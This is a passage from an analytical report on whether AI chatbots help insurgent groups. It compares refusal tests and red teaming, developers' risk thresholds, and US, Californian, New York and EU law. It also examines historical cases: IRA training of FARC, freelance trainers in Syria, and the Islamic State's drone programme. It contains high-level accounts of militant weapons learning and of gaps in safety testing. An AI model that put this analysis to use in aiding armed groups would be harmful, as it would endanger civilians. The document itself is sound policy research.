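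In a disallowed-content test, testers send the model requests that it should refuse, then score whether its answers break the rules. Red teaming is more flexible, because testers can rephrase a request or build up to it over a conversation. Both methods measure whether safeguards hold, but they don't measure uplift, because nobody tries to use the answers to carry out a task.

A refusal rate doesn't measure how useful the remaining answers are. If a model refuses 98 of 100 requests in the extremism category, the other two answers might contain something a commander could use, or only what he could find in any library. The score also depends on what the testers count as extremism, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic defines in these cards. If the category consists mostly of requests for propaganda, a high score would be weak evidence that the model refuses to help plan attacks.

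Refusal tests miss much of what the Nigerian factions asked for, even when a model scores perfectly. They can only include questions that the model ought to refuse, which rules out innocent-looking ones like the question about the motorcycle jump. Only a test of uplift could detect how much answers to such innocent-looking questions help an armed group.

Heath reports that the system cards include no tests of small-unit tactics, logistics or weapons upkeep, and no framework has a category for them. Some academic work covers tactical advice, including a 2025 benchmark called XGuard, but that too is a test of safeguards.

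Most of the leading developers, or their parent companies, also belong to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism. The forum runs a shared database of digital fingerprints of known terrorist images and videos, which helps platforms find copies. The database was built for propaganda, and a conversation about why an attack failed contains no known file for it to match.

### What the law counts as catastrophic

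According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. That would help explain why the laws concentrate on dangers similar to those in the frameworks.

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident, and the incident must be one of three kinds:

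- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- the model carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

An ordinary raid falls outside this definition, however many people it kills, because the weapons are conventional and humans fire them. A developer therefore has no duty under the definition to consider whether a chatbot helped plan the raid.

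New York's legislature originally set a higher threshold in the RAISE Act, defining "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused through CBRN weapons or by a model acting without meaningful human intervention. The legislature and the governor then agreed on amendments that brought the act closer to California's law.

The EU AI Act sets no minimum number of deaths for a "systemic risk", which includes "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security" that can spread at scale. Developers can use the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the Act. The code names four risks that developers must always assess: CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Heath points out that terrorism is not a separate category.

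Developers who sign the code must also look for other systemic risks, so one could decide to add conventional violence, but none is obliged to. The legal definition of systemic risk also requires a significant impact on the EU market, which attacks in northeast Nigeria might not have.

A more relevant part of the EU law requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and a single death can make an incident serious. But someone would first have to trace the death to the model, which is difficult when a commander used it and the fighter heard only his order. Reporting also happens after the harm, so it cannot replace testing before release.

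Companies now work with more than one definition of catastrophe. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework for its legal duties, covering the same four risks as the EU code. The *Frontier Governance Framework* says OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI therefore uses thousands of casualties as its own standard and more than 50 for California. Anthropic also handles the Californian definition separately from its own policy, which is about the most severe harms, such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems".

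### What government testers examine

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. In 2025, the department renamed the centre and told it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The UK AI Security Institute does similar work and also studies criminal misuse. Microsoft's testing agreements with both bodies extend to areas such as criminal misuse, but Heath found no sign that the agreements treat extremism as a distinct threat.

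In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, set up a multi-agency task force called Testing Risks of AI for National Security. The announcement listed "conventional military capabilities" among its subjects, along with CBRN, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, but did not explain what a test of those capabilities would measure. The phrase could refer to an enemy state designing better missiles or to an insurgent group planning a raid, so it is weak evidence that anyone has tested whether AI helps insurgents plan attacks.

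Other American efforts concern information more than testing. The proposed Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act would require intelligence officials to send Congress an assessment every year for six years, but it would not require developers to test anything. In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, the president asked national security agencies to defend against AI-enabled threats, according to War on the Rocks, which argues that the government still needs to build ways of sharing what it knows with AI companies. This gap could matter a good deal for insurgent groups, because a realistic test would need both the agencies' knowledge of how the groups fight and the companies' records of what users ask.

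### Forty raids

A hypothetical insurgent group might use AI advice in 40 raids over a year, killing 10 people in each. The raids would kill 400 people, but none would meet a threshold of more than 50 deaths in one incident. SB 53 also counts serious injuries, but each raid could seriously injure another 40 people without exceeding 50 casualties. The year's total would then be 400 dead and 1,600 seriously injured.

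| Definition | Harm it covers | Would the 40 raids count? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | No. Conventional violence is not a tracked category |
| Anthropic | The most severe potential harms, with no number | No. The harm is too small and has no threshold |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe" harm, or "significant" harm for CBRN, with no numbers | No. Conventional violence is outside the listed risks |
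| SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident of a listed kind | No. Each raid is too small and of the wrong kind |
| EU AI Act and code | Large-scale effects on health, safety or public security, with no number | Possibly, if a developer chose to add the risk |

These totals overstate AI's effect if the group would have attacked anyway. If each raid would have killed 8 people without AI, the uplift is 2 deaths per raid, or 80 over the year. That is still more than 50, but an investigator looking at a single raid could hardly tell whether a chatbot had raised the number of deaths from 8 to 10. The increase might show only in a comparison of many raids.

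SB 53 would not cover the raids even if it had a lower casualty threshold or added up deaths across incidents, because it excludes attacks that people carry out with conventional weapons.

### The case for concentrating on the worst harms

OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. It addresses smaller harms through other safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote in a 2025 post about its framework that it similarly aims to address risks "in proportion to their severity".

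Some harms leave no chance to correct a mistake. OpenAI warns that a new biological threat could kill millions, and that society would have few safeguards once it spread. A developer that learns its model has helped insurgents carry out raids can tighten its safeguards before the next raid. This comes too late for the first victims, but it can limit the total number.

Another reason is that lack of knowledge may be the main barrier to some weapons. Anthropic's higher threshold rests on the judgement that a shortage of human expertise now stops most attempts to develop new chemical and biological weapons. If a model supplies that expertise, little else may stop a well-funded team. Insurgents face other barriers that advice cannot remove, though this argument is weaker for an established group that has already overcome most of them.

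Dangerous biological knowledge is also narrow enough for companies to block while turning away relatively few legitimate users. Suppose 10,000 people a day ask a chatbot about a specialised area of biology, and 10 are malicious. A filter that stops 90 percent of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the others would stop 9 malicious users and block about 100 legitimate ones, some of whom could apply for an exemption. Now suppose 1 million people ask about vehicle repair, first aid and transport, and 100 belong to armed groups. The same filter would stop 90 of the fighters and block about 10,000 other people. The company would turn away about 111 innocent people for each fighter it stopped, compared with 11 for each malicious user in the biology case.

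These invented figures support letting models answer most logistics questions, but they are a weak reason to neglect all conventional violence. Bomb design is a much narrower subject than transport, and few people have a legitimate need for it. The figures also apply only to blocking, and a company can measure how much its model helps with logistics without refusing to answer anyone.

Finally, good tests need specialists, participants and time. A team that spends months studying raids has less time for biology, where a missed danger could be far worse. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 changes, adds that people will probably notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse happens. Developers can then withdraw a model they serve through their own systems.

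The Nigerian case is a reason to doubt that warning. About three years passed between the factions' first chatbot lessons and Juelich's study. Providers may have noticed some of the accounts earlier, but the public record does not show that anyone recognised the pattern while it was developing. For conventional violence, small-scale misuse is a sign of worse to come but also accounts for most of the harm.

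### Harm that accumulates

The main objection to severity thresholds is that they miss harm that adds up across many small attacks. If testers ask only whether a model could help cause an event above a certain size, they get the same answer whether it contributes to one small attack or a thousand. In a related criticism of the frameworks, Heath argues that terrorism needs its own assessment because it differs from the malicious use of CBRN weapons.

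Companies do not intend their frameworks to cover every danger, and they rely on usage policies, monitoring and refusals to deal with the rest. But the published tests for these other dangers measure refusals, so they cannot show whether the remaining harm is small. A developer might be right that its model adds little to an insurgent group's abilities, but it would be relying on judgement, whereas it demands measurements for biological risks.

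Some thresholds can account for small effects that add up. Google DeepMind's main levels refer to additional expected harm, which can include many small attacks as well as one large one, but the company applies this measure only to the risks on its list. OpenAI compares its models with a fixed 2021 baseline, so a series of models that each add a little will eventually show a large gain. If it compared each model only with the one before, it might never see a gain worth acting on.

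Comparisons between companies' models can hide accumulation in the same way. When Google DeepMind decides whether a release is acceptable, it may consider whether rival models are just as capable and have weaker safeguards, since its own model would then add little risk. This is reasonable for a single release, but the Nigerian units used several competing chatbots. If every developer reasons this way, the help available to such groups can keep growing even though each company is right that its own model made little difference.

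## Visiting instructors: the IRA in Colombia and private trainers in Syria

Insurgent groups took advice from outsiders long before chatbots existed, usually from people who taught them in person. Two cases help to show how useful such advice is. Members of the Provisional IRA allegedly trained Colombian guerrillas around 2001, and freelance instructors taught rebels in north-west Syria from about 2016. The strongest rebel group there later reorganised its forces and led the offensive that overthrew the government in 2024.

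### How the IRA taught itself

By 2001 the Provisional IRA had been learning for about three decades. RAND's *Aptitude for Destruction* reports that in the group's early years, its own bombs killed more of its members than the British Army did. Deaths per bombing fell greatly as the group improved. Officials interviewed by the researchers estimated that it eventually learned to use more than 30 kinds of weapon.

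The IRA relied for much of this skill on a few master bomb-makers, who became experts through constant practice and experiment as they worked to overcome each new countermeasure by the security forces. RAND notes that people who want such tacit knowledge often have to meet the expert face to face. An experienced IRA engineer could therefore offer another group knowledge that a copy of his plans would not, such as what had failed and why.

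### The arrests in Bogotá

On 11 August 2001, Colombian authorities detained three Irishmen, James Monaghan, Martin McCauley and Niall Connolly, at Bogotá's airport. They were travelling under false names and had flown in from a zone that the government had demilitarised for peace talks with the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), a left-wing group that had fought the state since 1964. The three had spent five weeks in FARC-controlled areas, according to DW. Prosecutors accused them of training FARC fighters to make and use explosives.

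Colombian judges disagreed about the evidence. The Corte Suprema de Justicia (Supreme Court) recounts the history in *Proceso No 24376* (2007). In April 2004 a trial judge convicted the three men of using false documents but acquitted them of training. That December an appeal court convicted them of training as well, and sentenced McCauley to 17 years and the other two to 17 and a half. They fled to Ireland. In April 2020 Colombia granted them an amnesty, which lifted the punishment but did not settle what they had done.

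Lawyers for McCauley and Monaghan also appealed to the Supreme Court, where they attacked each main part of the case.

| Evidence | Why it suggested training | What the defence answered |
|---|---|---|
| Traces of explosives on the men's belongings | US embassy staff got positive results from a detection machine | A Colombian laboratory found no traces, and a defence expert said the machine could give false results |
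| Testimony from four former FARC fighters | They linked foreigners to training | They contradicted themselves, and one placed Monaghan in Colombia when he was in Ireland |
| False passports | The men seemed to be preparing a crime | Irish people with a past in the conflict often used other names to avoid harassment by the British authorities |
| Five weeks in FARC territory | Tourism or reporting seemed an unlikely reason to go | Many foreigners visited, and the men wanted to see a peace process similar to their own |

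One former fighter testified that in late February 2001 he drove Monaghan to a place where rebels could "practice what had been taught", according to the Irish Echo. If tacit knowledge mattered, we would expect lessons to be followed by practice. But the witness also said that he had little knowledge of time because he was illiterate, and the defence questioned how he could be sure of his dates.

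The false documents and the visit are well established. It remains disputed whether the men taught anyone and, if so, what they taught and for how long.

### Why a group would send people

Researchers have been more willing than the trial judge to accept that the training happened. RAND's 2007 study of 11 armed groups and the skills they exchanged, *Sharing the Dragon's Teeth*, states in its summary that the IRA taught FARC about mortars, bombs and guerrilla tactics, and that these skills helped FARC fight better in cities in 2001. According to DW's *US Report Links IRA to Colombia Terrorists*, a committee of the US House of Representatives went further and attributed FARC's progress in urban attacks to several years of IRA training.

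Even if both are right about the training, its effect is hard to isolate. The committee also reported contacts between FARC and Iranians, Cubans and members of the Basque group ETA. FARC members had trained in Vietnam in 1990, and other Colombian guerrillas passed on what they had learned in Cuba and El Salvador. FARC also wrote its own manuals and studied its past attacks, so it was already capable. A few weeks of foreign teaching could have solved a particular technical problem, but could hardly have created FARC's ability to fight.

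Sending people was also dangerous. The arrests threatened both the Colombian talks and the Good Friday Agreement, the 1998 deal that largely ended the conflict in Northern Ireland. If the men did go to teach, their leaders must have expected a benefit they couldn't get by sending documents. An instructor can watch a student work, notice mistakes the student misses, and stay until the student gets it right. FARC's territory had room for such training without much fear of the police.

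The visit could have served purposes other than training. The IRA reportedly received cash and used the zone to experiment with its own weapons, and neither of these required FARC to learn anything. So the risk the two groups took is only moderate evidence that documents would have failed to teach FARC the same skills.

RAND found a similar exchange in the southern Philippines, where Jemaah Islamiyah trained local militants in return for safe havens. The training made the local groups more effective and helped increase the number of their attacks between 2003 and 2005. In most of the exchanges the researchers studied, both sides gained some operational benefit. A group with nothing to trade could never have attracted an IRA engineer, but it can use an AI chatbot without providing shelter or a place to test weapons.

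### Freelance trainers in Syria

At first, many Syrian rebel groups learned tactics from foreign advisers and deserters from the government army, according to the Syria Justice and Accountability Centre's *Militant Enterprises*. Small private outfits later sold or donated training to jihadist groups. The best known was Malhama Tactical, which an Uzbek jihadist called Abu Rofiq founded in 2015 or 2016.

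An article reproduced by Small Wars Journal counted only ten members in the group, from Uzbekistan and the Russian Caucasus, and credited much of its fame to relentless marketing on social media. Insight Threat Intelligence's *The Jihadi Private Military Company* puts the number at about a dozen at first and an estimated 50 trainers later. The trainers taught tactics and weapons maintenance, and sometimes fought alongside their students.

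Even a small staff can reach many fighters. In a hypothetical example, 50 trainers who each taught a four-week course to 20 fighters 12 times a year would teach 12,000 people, while ten trainers would teach 2,400. According to HSToday's *Blackwater-Style Jihadist Training Firm Teases 'Many Operations' in the Works*, Malhama claimed that some of its former students had become trainers themselves, which would extend its reach. But four weeks is a short time to learn small-unit tactics, so most of the practice would have to happen afterwards, under the fighters' own commanders.

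Malhama's closest partner was Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), an Islamist group that grew out of al-Qaeda's Syrian branch and came to dominate the north-west. Accounts differ on how close they were. The Syria Justice and Accountability Centre says HTS absorbed Malhama in 2017, after the reported death of Malhama's founder. Aymenn Jawad Al-Tamimi (2022), a researcher who interviewed a later leader of Malhama, says it claimed to work with several factions but worked most closely with HTS. That leader resigned in October 2021, and little was heard of Malhama in 2022.

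The timing makes it hard to credit these trainers with the rebels' eventual victory. Malhama was active by mid-2016, and the rebels lost Aleppo that December. HTS and its allies then lost much more ground in the government's offensive of 2019 and early 2020. The rebels won in 2024, about three years after Malhama's leader had resigned. Russian aircraft supported the government in the earlier battles, so the defeats do not prove that the training was useless, but they do show that expert instructors were not enough on their own. The trainers may also have had a delayed effect through their students, which nobody has measured.

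### What Hayat Tahrir al-Sham changed

HTS responded to its defeat by reforming the whole organisation. Its military chief, Abu Hassan al-Hamwi, said the rebels concluded that "the fundamental problem was the absence of unified leadership", according to The Jerusalem Post. The group developed a new military doctrine, an agreed way of fighting that every unit learns so that commanders can predict what others will do. The doctrine was meant to turn scattered fighters into a disciplined force.

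In December 2021 HTS opened a military academy to train professional officers. According to Just Security, the academy's role in integrating the smaller factions that HTS had taken over since 2017 was even more important than the officer training. Officers from these former rival groups learned the same methods together. Specialised units, including one for drones and one for special operations, received further instruction.

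HTS also had to win over groups outside its control. Hasan Dugheim, a former official in the Turkish-backed Syrian National Army, had fiercely opposed the HTS leader, Abu Muhammad al-Jawlani. He told New Lines Magazine (*Syria's New Rulers Are Working To Unify Military Power*) that Jawlani invited him to talks in 2021, which continued until they had a plan to merge some factions for an offensive. The coalition that eventually attacked included HTS, four other Syrian rebel groups and contingents of foreign fighters (CTC Sentinel, 2026). One of these contingents, the Uyghur-led Turkistan Islamic Party, kept its own name and flag.

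The offensive began on 27 November 2024. Government lines around Aleppo collapsed within a few days, and the rebels entered Damascus early on 8 December (Seif EL-Nasr, 2025, *How Ahmed Al-Shara Prepared the Ground for the Liberation Battle*). In *The Patient Efforts Behind Hayat Tahrir al-Sham's Success in Aleppo*, Zelin (2024) argues that HTS could not have captured Aleppo without the changes it had made over the previous four and a half years.

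### How much of the victory came from training

Several things changed between the defeat of 2020 and the victory of 2024, and each could explain part of the result.

| Factor | What changed | What it could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Training | An academy, professional officers and specialised units | A well-coordinated first assault |
| Unity of command | Former rivals agreed on a joint plan | Several groups attacking together instead of fighting one another |
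| Money | HTS ran its own administration and taxed trade | Wages, workshops and years of preparation |
| Drones and other weapons | Local production of drones, rockets, armoured vehicles and night-vision equipment | More firepower than in 2020 |
| Foreign backing | Turkish troops in the north-west discouraged another government offensive | Time to rebuild |
| Government weakness | Soldiers were poorly paid, Russia was fighting in Ukraine, and Hizballah had just fought Israel | A rapid collapse after the first defeat |

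Among the victors, al-Hamwi stresses unified leadership, while senior HTS figures told The Independent that locally made weapons were pivotal. All of them had reason to credit their own preparation more than the enemy's weakness.

Training probably mattered most in the first days, when the rebels had to break through defended lines. The speed of their advance after Aleppo fell suggests that many government soldiers put up little resistance, and a less skilled force might also have reached Damascus from there. But without the initial breakthrough, the army's weakness might have stayed hidden longer.

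Foreign backing alone cannot explain the result. The Syrian National Army received more direct support from Turkey than HTS did, but its factions remained divided and it did not lead the offensive. The comparison suggests that unity of command mattered more than outside help, though the two forces also differed in their aims and the territory they held.

The factors also depended on one another. Money paid for the academy, the ceasefire gave officers time to attend it, and unity of command meant that what they learned applied across the force. No one can reliably say how much each factor contributed to the victory. The Syrian case does support the narrower point that training seems to have helped once an organisation existed that could use it.

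### Biddle's theory of institutions and stakes

Stephen Biddle, a professor of international and public affairs at Columbia University, offers a general explanation for cases like this in his book *Nonstate Warfare* (2021). He challenges the assumption that states and non-state groups fight in fundamentally different ways, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' teaching notes, also titled *Nonstate Warfare*. He places all forces on one scale. At one end are fighters who avoid battle, hide among civilians and give up ground. At the other are armies that mass their troops to seize and hold territory. Most real forces, including regular armies, fight somewhere in between.

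Methods in the middle of the scale are effective against modern firepower but difficult. Fighters have to spread out into small units, use cover, and still coordinate their movement and fire with people they may not be able to see. Each unit relies on specialists and on other units, and a unit that arrives late or runs away can leave the rest exposed.

Biddle argues that two political conditions largely decide whether a group can do this:

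- Institutions. Where authority belongs to an office, commanders can specialise, delegate and replace one another. Where it belongs to a person, a leader may see a skilled subordinate or a strong unit as a rival, and promote loyal people instead of competent ones.
- Stakes. Members accept long training, central control and heavy risks more readily when they believe that losing would threaten their survival. If they have less to lose, each faction has more reason to protect its own fighters and let others take the risk.

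According to CFR, he considers these conditions more important than weapons. His leading example is Hizballah, which defended ground in its 2006 war with Israel in a way that many observers associated with a regular army. An elected council chose Hizballah's secretary-general and oversaw its political and military work, and decisions depended largely on "the authority of office . . . rather than personality".

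His other cases are the Jaish al-Mahdi militia in Iraq, the Somali National Alliance, the forces that fought over Croatia's independence, and the Viet Cong. They let him compare groups that had formal institutions, such as the Viet Cong, with groups that depended on a leader's personal following, such as Jaish al-Mahdi. Croatia is useful because its forces were hastily improvised when the war began in 1991 and were much better organised by 1995.

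HTS fits the theory well. Maher, reviewing the book in *Land Power Library* for the Australian Army's research centre, names the group among those that have governed territory and used fast offensives of a kind Western armies admire. The group's history also helps to separate Biddle's two conditions, stakes and institutions. The rebels lost in 2016 and 2019 even though their stakes were already very high, so high stakes alone were not enough. Before they won, their institutions changed much more than their stakes did.

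One objection to Biddle's theory is that success may produce institutions as well as result from them. HTS could open an academy because it held territory, collected taxes and enjoyed a ceasefire, and a group on the run has none of these. Iran armed, funded and trained Hizballah for decades, so some of the institutional strength that Biddle credits may reflect that help. Institutions are also hard to judge when an analyst already knows who fought well, because the same committees look like sound organisation in a winning group and bureaucracy in a losing one. With so few cases, one doubtful judgement can change the pattern. A review of *Nonstate Warfare* on the blog Fuldapocalypse Fiction accepts the basic premise but calls the book's execution significantly flawed.

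Even if the theory is only roughly right, it matters for AI, because it means many groups fight badly for reasons that information cannot fix. A chatbot could describe a sensible command structure in a minute, but HTS took about three years to get from its first talks with a former enemy to a joint offensive. The delay had little to do with a lack of ideas about how to organise an army.

### If manuals have not worked, what can advice add?

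Armies have published field manuals for generations, and many are free online. They explain small-unit tactics clearly, yet most armed groups that could read them still fight poorly. This is a serious objection to the claim that AI advice will make insurgents much more capable. There are two main answers to it.

#### Discipline and practice are the bottleneck

On this view, the manuals are good enough, and groups fail because they do not rehearse, obey orders or stay together. A chatbot that explained the same material better would not solve these problems. The Nigerian fighters who died learning to jump a trench on motorcycles had advice but lacked skill.

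RAND names several groups that learned poorly. Bolivia's Tupac Katari Guerrilla Army had about 100 members but could not continue after the authorities captured its leaders. Black Star, in Greece, relied on two simple methods and showed neither the interest nor the ability to develop others. Neither group seems to have failed because it lacked a better manual. RAND acknowledges that the evidence is limited, because some short-lived groups may be established ones using a different name.

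Syria supports this answer too. Malhama's trainers offered far more than a manual could, because they were experienced and could correct mistakes in person. They still could not prevent the defeats of 2016 to 2020, so AI-generated text should help less than they did.

#### Adaptation to local problems is the bottleneck

The other answer is that manuals fail because armies write them for units with radios, medics, trained sergeants and regular supplies. A group that lacks half of these has to decide which parts of a manual still apply, and that takes judgement from someone who understands the reasons behind the instructions. A good adviser supplies this judgement, and a chatbot might too if the group describes its situation well.

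Hizballah's experience supports this view. Its state sponsors gave it anti-tank missiles and taught its fighters to use them, but the methods they taught left crews exposed to counterattack. According to RAND, the group had to develop its own. Competent fighters with real instructors still had to adapt. But the group was disciplined and solved the problem without an outside adviser, so an adviser might have helped it do so faster and with fewer losses.

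FARC and the Philippine militants had both fought for years before the visiting instructors came, and both reportedly improved soon afterwards. If RAND is right about them, this is further evidence that experienced groups can have discipline but lack specific knowledge.

#### When each answer is right

The two answers may apply to different groups. An attack needs a plan that suits the situation and a unit that can carry it out, so the value of better advice depends on how well the unit performs. The table uses invented figures and assumes that the chance of having a suitable plan and the chance of carrying it out are independent.

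| Group | Plan suits the situation, without AI | Unit can carry it out | Success without AI | Success if AI raises suitable plans to 80% | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 50% | 20% | 10% | 16% | 6 points |
| Trained, without good advisers | 50% | 80% | 40% | 64% | 24 points |
| Trained, with good advisers | 75% | 80% | 60% | 64% | 4 points |

The same advice helps the trained group without advisers four times as much as the untrained one. But a trained group that already has good advisers gains least, because its baseline is higher. On these assumptions, the largest uplift goes to organised groups that have met a problem outside their experience, such as an unfamiliar captured weapon or a new kind of defence. FARC in 2001 and Boko Haram's factions may have been in this position.

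A chatbot is still a poorer adviser than a visiting instructor because it depends on what its users tell it, and an inexperienced squad leader may not notice an important mistake. An instructor standing beside him would see it. The instructor could also refuse to let an unprepared unit proceed, and his reputation might persuade fighters who would ignore a chatbot's advice.

Instructors are scarce, expensive and at risk of arrest. The three Irishmen spent five weeks in FARC territory, whereas a group with a chatbot can ask it new questions every day for years. The group also does not have to send anyone through an airport, one of the points at which the authorities noticed the alleged training in Colombia. However, an account with an AI provider creates other evidence.

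## How armed groups learned to build and use drones

The spread of a fighting skill is easier to track with drones than with infantry training, because researchers can date a group's first drone attack and count later ones. The Islamic State began dropping small bombs from modified hobby drones in Iraq and Syria in late 2016. Armed groups in Africa, Latin America and Asia now do the same, but some took about eight years to start. AI advice could make the next such delay much shorter if most of this one came from a lack of knowledge, but it would help much less if the cause was supply or practice.

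### The Islamic State's programme

The Islamic State was interested in drones by 2013 at the latest, and by mid-2014 its propaganda included footage filmed from the air. Its early attempts to use drones as weapons often failed. In October 2016, two attacks on Kurdish forces in Iraq failed before a third killed two soldiers, according to International Review's *Islamic State's Armed Drone Program*. Three months later, the group released a video of quadcopters, the small four-rotor drones popular with videographers, dropping munitions on vehicles and crowds. Rassler's *The Islamic State and Drones* (2018) puts the peak in spring 2017, at 60 to more than 100 attacks a month across Iraq and Syria.

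The group had prepared for at least a year. The Combating Terrorism Center (2017), a research institute at the US Military Academy, analysed 21 internal documents from Mosul, which appear to date from 2015. They include 11 equipment lists, six receipts or purchase forms and two reports on drone flights. For each report, the operators filled in a standard four-page form with the type of mission, a checklist of equipment and tools, and whether the flight succeeded. The form already listed bombing as a type of mission, though both surviving reports describe training flights.

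A form like this supports the kinds of organisational learning that Jackson and colleagues describe. An operator who wrote down why a flight had failed left a record for others, and crews in two provinces used the same brigade's form. But two reports are too few to show how regularly operators filled in the forms, or whether anyone read them and changed anything as a result.

Buying drones took more people and money than modifying them. Rassler found that the group bought drones and parts from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. Two Bangladeshi brothers ran part of this network through technology businesses in Britain, Bangladesh and Spain. In December 2015 an air strike in Syria killed one brother, Siful Haque Sujan, and police in Britain and Bangladesh arrested several associates within days. The drone campaign peaked more than a year later, so the group probably had other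 suppliers. Investigators traced nine captured quadcopters to sellers the brothers had not used.

The Islamic State also held cities with factories. For its rockets and mortars, a central authority set specifications, separate workshops made the parts, and inspectors checked the results. Rassler believes that the drone programme followed a similar approach. The drones were fairly simple, and one industry specialist told the Combating Terrorism Center that a "sophisticated high schooler" could put the equipment together. The group also asked engineers and scientists for help through Telegram channels, so it sought remote technical advice years before chatbots.

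### The pace around Mosul and the defenders' answer

Reports of how often the group used drones around Mosul vary widely. General Raymond Thomas, who commanded US special operations forces, recalled 70 drones in the air over 24 hours in early 2017. Michael Knights and Alexander Mello, in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Defeat by Annihilation*, cite a report of up to 70 attacks a day by February. At that rate the group would have passed Rassler's monthly figure in two days. Seventy was probably the total for the worst day, and it may include drones that were only filming.

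The number of casualties is also uncertain. Military officials believed that the drone bombs killed more than a dozen people, while a surgeon in Mosul estimated that his hospital alone received at least ten injured patients a day. Knights and Mello conclude that the attacks caused few casualties among Iraqi troops but wore down their morale. Archambault and Veilleux-Lepage go further in *The Islamic State Drone Program*, arguing that the group innovated mainly in its use of drones for propaganda. Both judgements leave out part of the military effect, because drones also helped the group scout and direct its other weapons.

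At first, troops on the ground could only shoot at the drones with rifles and machine guns. The United States then moved jamming equipment to the front line, and coalition aircraft struck launch sites. Armed drone attacks in east Mosul fell, although the wider campaign had not yet peaked. By September 2017, reported sightings had fallen to seven for the month. The group's loss of territory also contributed to the decline. It had lost Mosul by then and was losing Raqqa, its Syrian capital, which left it less space to build drones, store them and train crews.

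### What the group lost with its bomb-makers

The Islamic State's vehicle bombs offer a way to test whether an organisation keeps its knowledge after its experts die. Broekaert and Clarke attribute the bombs' decline late in the battle of Mosul mainly to the deaths of skilled engineers. They add that these losses weakened the group's institutional memory.

Tveteraas (2024), in *Under the Hood*, helps to explain why such deaths would matter. She used internal documents and interviews from Mosul and Baghdad to study how the group improved its suicide vehicles between 2014 and 2017. Every attack killed the driver, but the group kept the same people in support, coordination and production jobs as far as it could, and they carried the lessons from one attack to the next. If those people died too, the group lost the members who had learned from earlier attacks.

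However, Knights and Mello describe an earlier decline with other causes. Early in the urban battle, the group averaged about ten vehicle bombs a day, and half reached their targets. By January 2017 it managed one or two a day, and fewer than one in six reached their targets, so successful attacks fell from about five a day to fewer than one every three days. The vehicles also tended to have less armour and carry less explosive.

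Knights and Mello attribute this decline largely to air strikes, which cut the bridges between the western workshops and the eastern front and destroyed workshops and hiding places. Iraqi troops had also learned to barricade their positions. These setbacks could have happened even if every engineer had survived.

Broekaert and Clarke describe the end of the battle, about six months later, when losses among engineers could have made the shortage worse. A strike on a workshop can destroy the tools and kill the people who use them, so the causes are hard to separate. The case is reasonable evidence that skill stayed with particular people, but it cannot show how much of the decline their deaths caused.

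Designs were easier to preserve. According to the Middle East Institute's *Car Bombs as Weapons of War*, the Islamic State shared advanced vehicle-bomb designs with its branches as far away as Nigeria and the Philippines. A chatbot might help a surviving member understand a dead engineer's drawings, but he would still have to learn to judge the quality of the work, a skill the engineer had gained through repeated practice.

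### Three explanations of who adopts what

#### Four phases of adoption

Gartenstein-Ross, Clarke and Shear (2020), in *Terrorists and Technological Innovation*, divide the process into four phases:

1. Early adoption: a group tries a new technology and does badly with it.
2. Iteration: manufacturers improve the product for ordinary customers, and the group's results improve unevenly.
3. Breakthrough: the group's success rate rises sharply.
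4. Competition: companies and governments develop countermeasures, and each side adapts to the other.

Armed groups' history with drones begins in 1994, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo crashed a remote-controlled helicopter that it had fitted out for a chemical attack. The breakthrough came about 20 years later, when cheap and reliable quadcopters went on sale. For most of that time, the main obstacle was that no such product existed, and advice could not have changed that.

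The Islamic State fits this account fairly well. Its early attacks failed, it improved quickly, and its enemies responded. But the last two phases overlapped, because the Americans were already jamming drones before the campaign peaked. The full sequence also combines groups that had little to do with one another. Nothing suggests that the Islamic State learned from Aum's crash, so the curve describes the history of a technology better than how any one group learned.

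The four phases have no fixed length, so they are a poor guide to when a breakthrough will come. They also describe groups that persisted. CSIS argues that most terrorist groups are not very innovative, because innovation is expensive and dangerous, so many may never get beyond a few bad trials. A group that fails in its first attempt with a chatbot could later learn to use it well, or it could give up.

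#### Adoption capacity

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, developed his theory of adoption capacity for armed groups by studying why some took up suicide bombing and others did not. As Broekaert and Clarke summarise it, adoption depends on a group's own capacity to innovate and on its links with other groups, especially those also trying new methods.

The first part describes the Islamic State well. It had money, factories, territory and officials who required paperwork. The second part fits less well. The group's most useful outside contacts seem to have been suppliers and foreign recruits, and no other group is known to have taught it to bomb from quadcopters. In October 2016 the Combating Terrorism Center identified only four terrorist organisations with real drone programmes: the Islamic State, Hizballah, Hamas and Jabhat Fateh al-Sham, the Syrian group that became the core of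 HTS. All four held territory and had developed organisations. That supports Horowitz's emphasis on capacity, though holding territory also makes it easier to store and test equipment.

#### Lethal empowerment

Audrey Kurth Cronin, who studies terrorism and technology, argues in her theory of lethal empowerment that militants prefer technologies that are cheap, simple, easy to carry and hide, and available in shops. They also favour technologies that work well together. RealClearHistory's *Terrorists Embrace Technology* (2020), a review of her book, gives the earlier example of Somali fighters who used handheld radios and mobile phones in 1993.

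Hobby quadcopters meet almost all of Cronin's conditions, but the Islamic State's purchase lists from 2015 do not include any. They include bodies for small fixed-wing aircraft, even though the group later used quadcopters for its main bombing campaign. Its planners may have obtained quadcopters in other ways, or they may have been slow to see which type of drone would serve them best.

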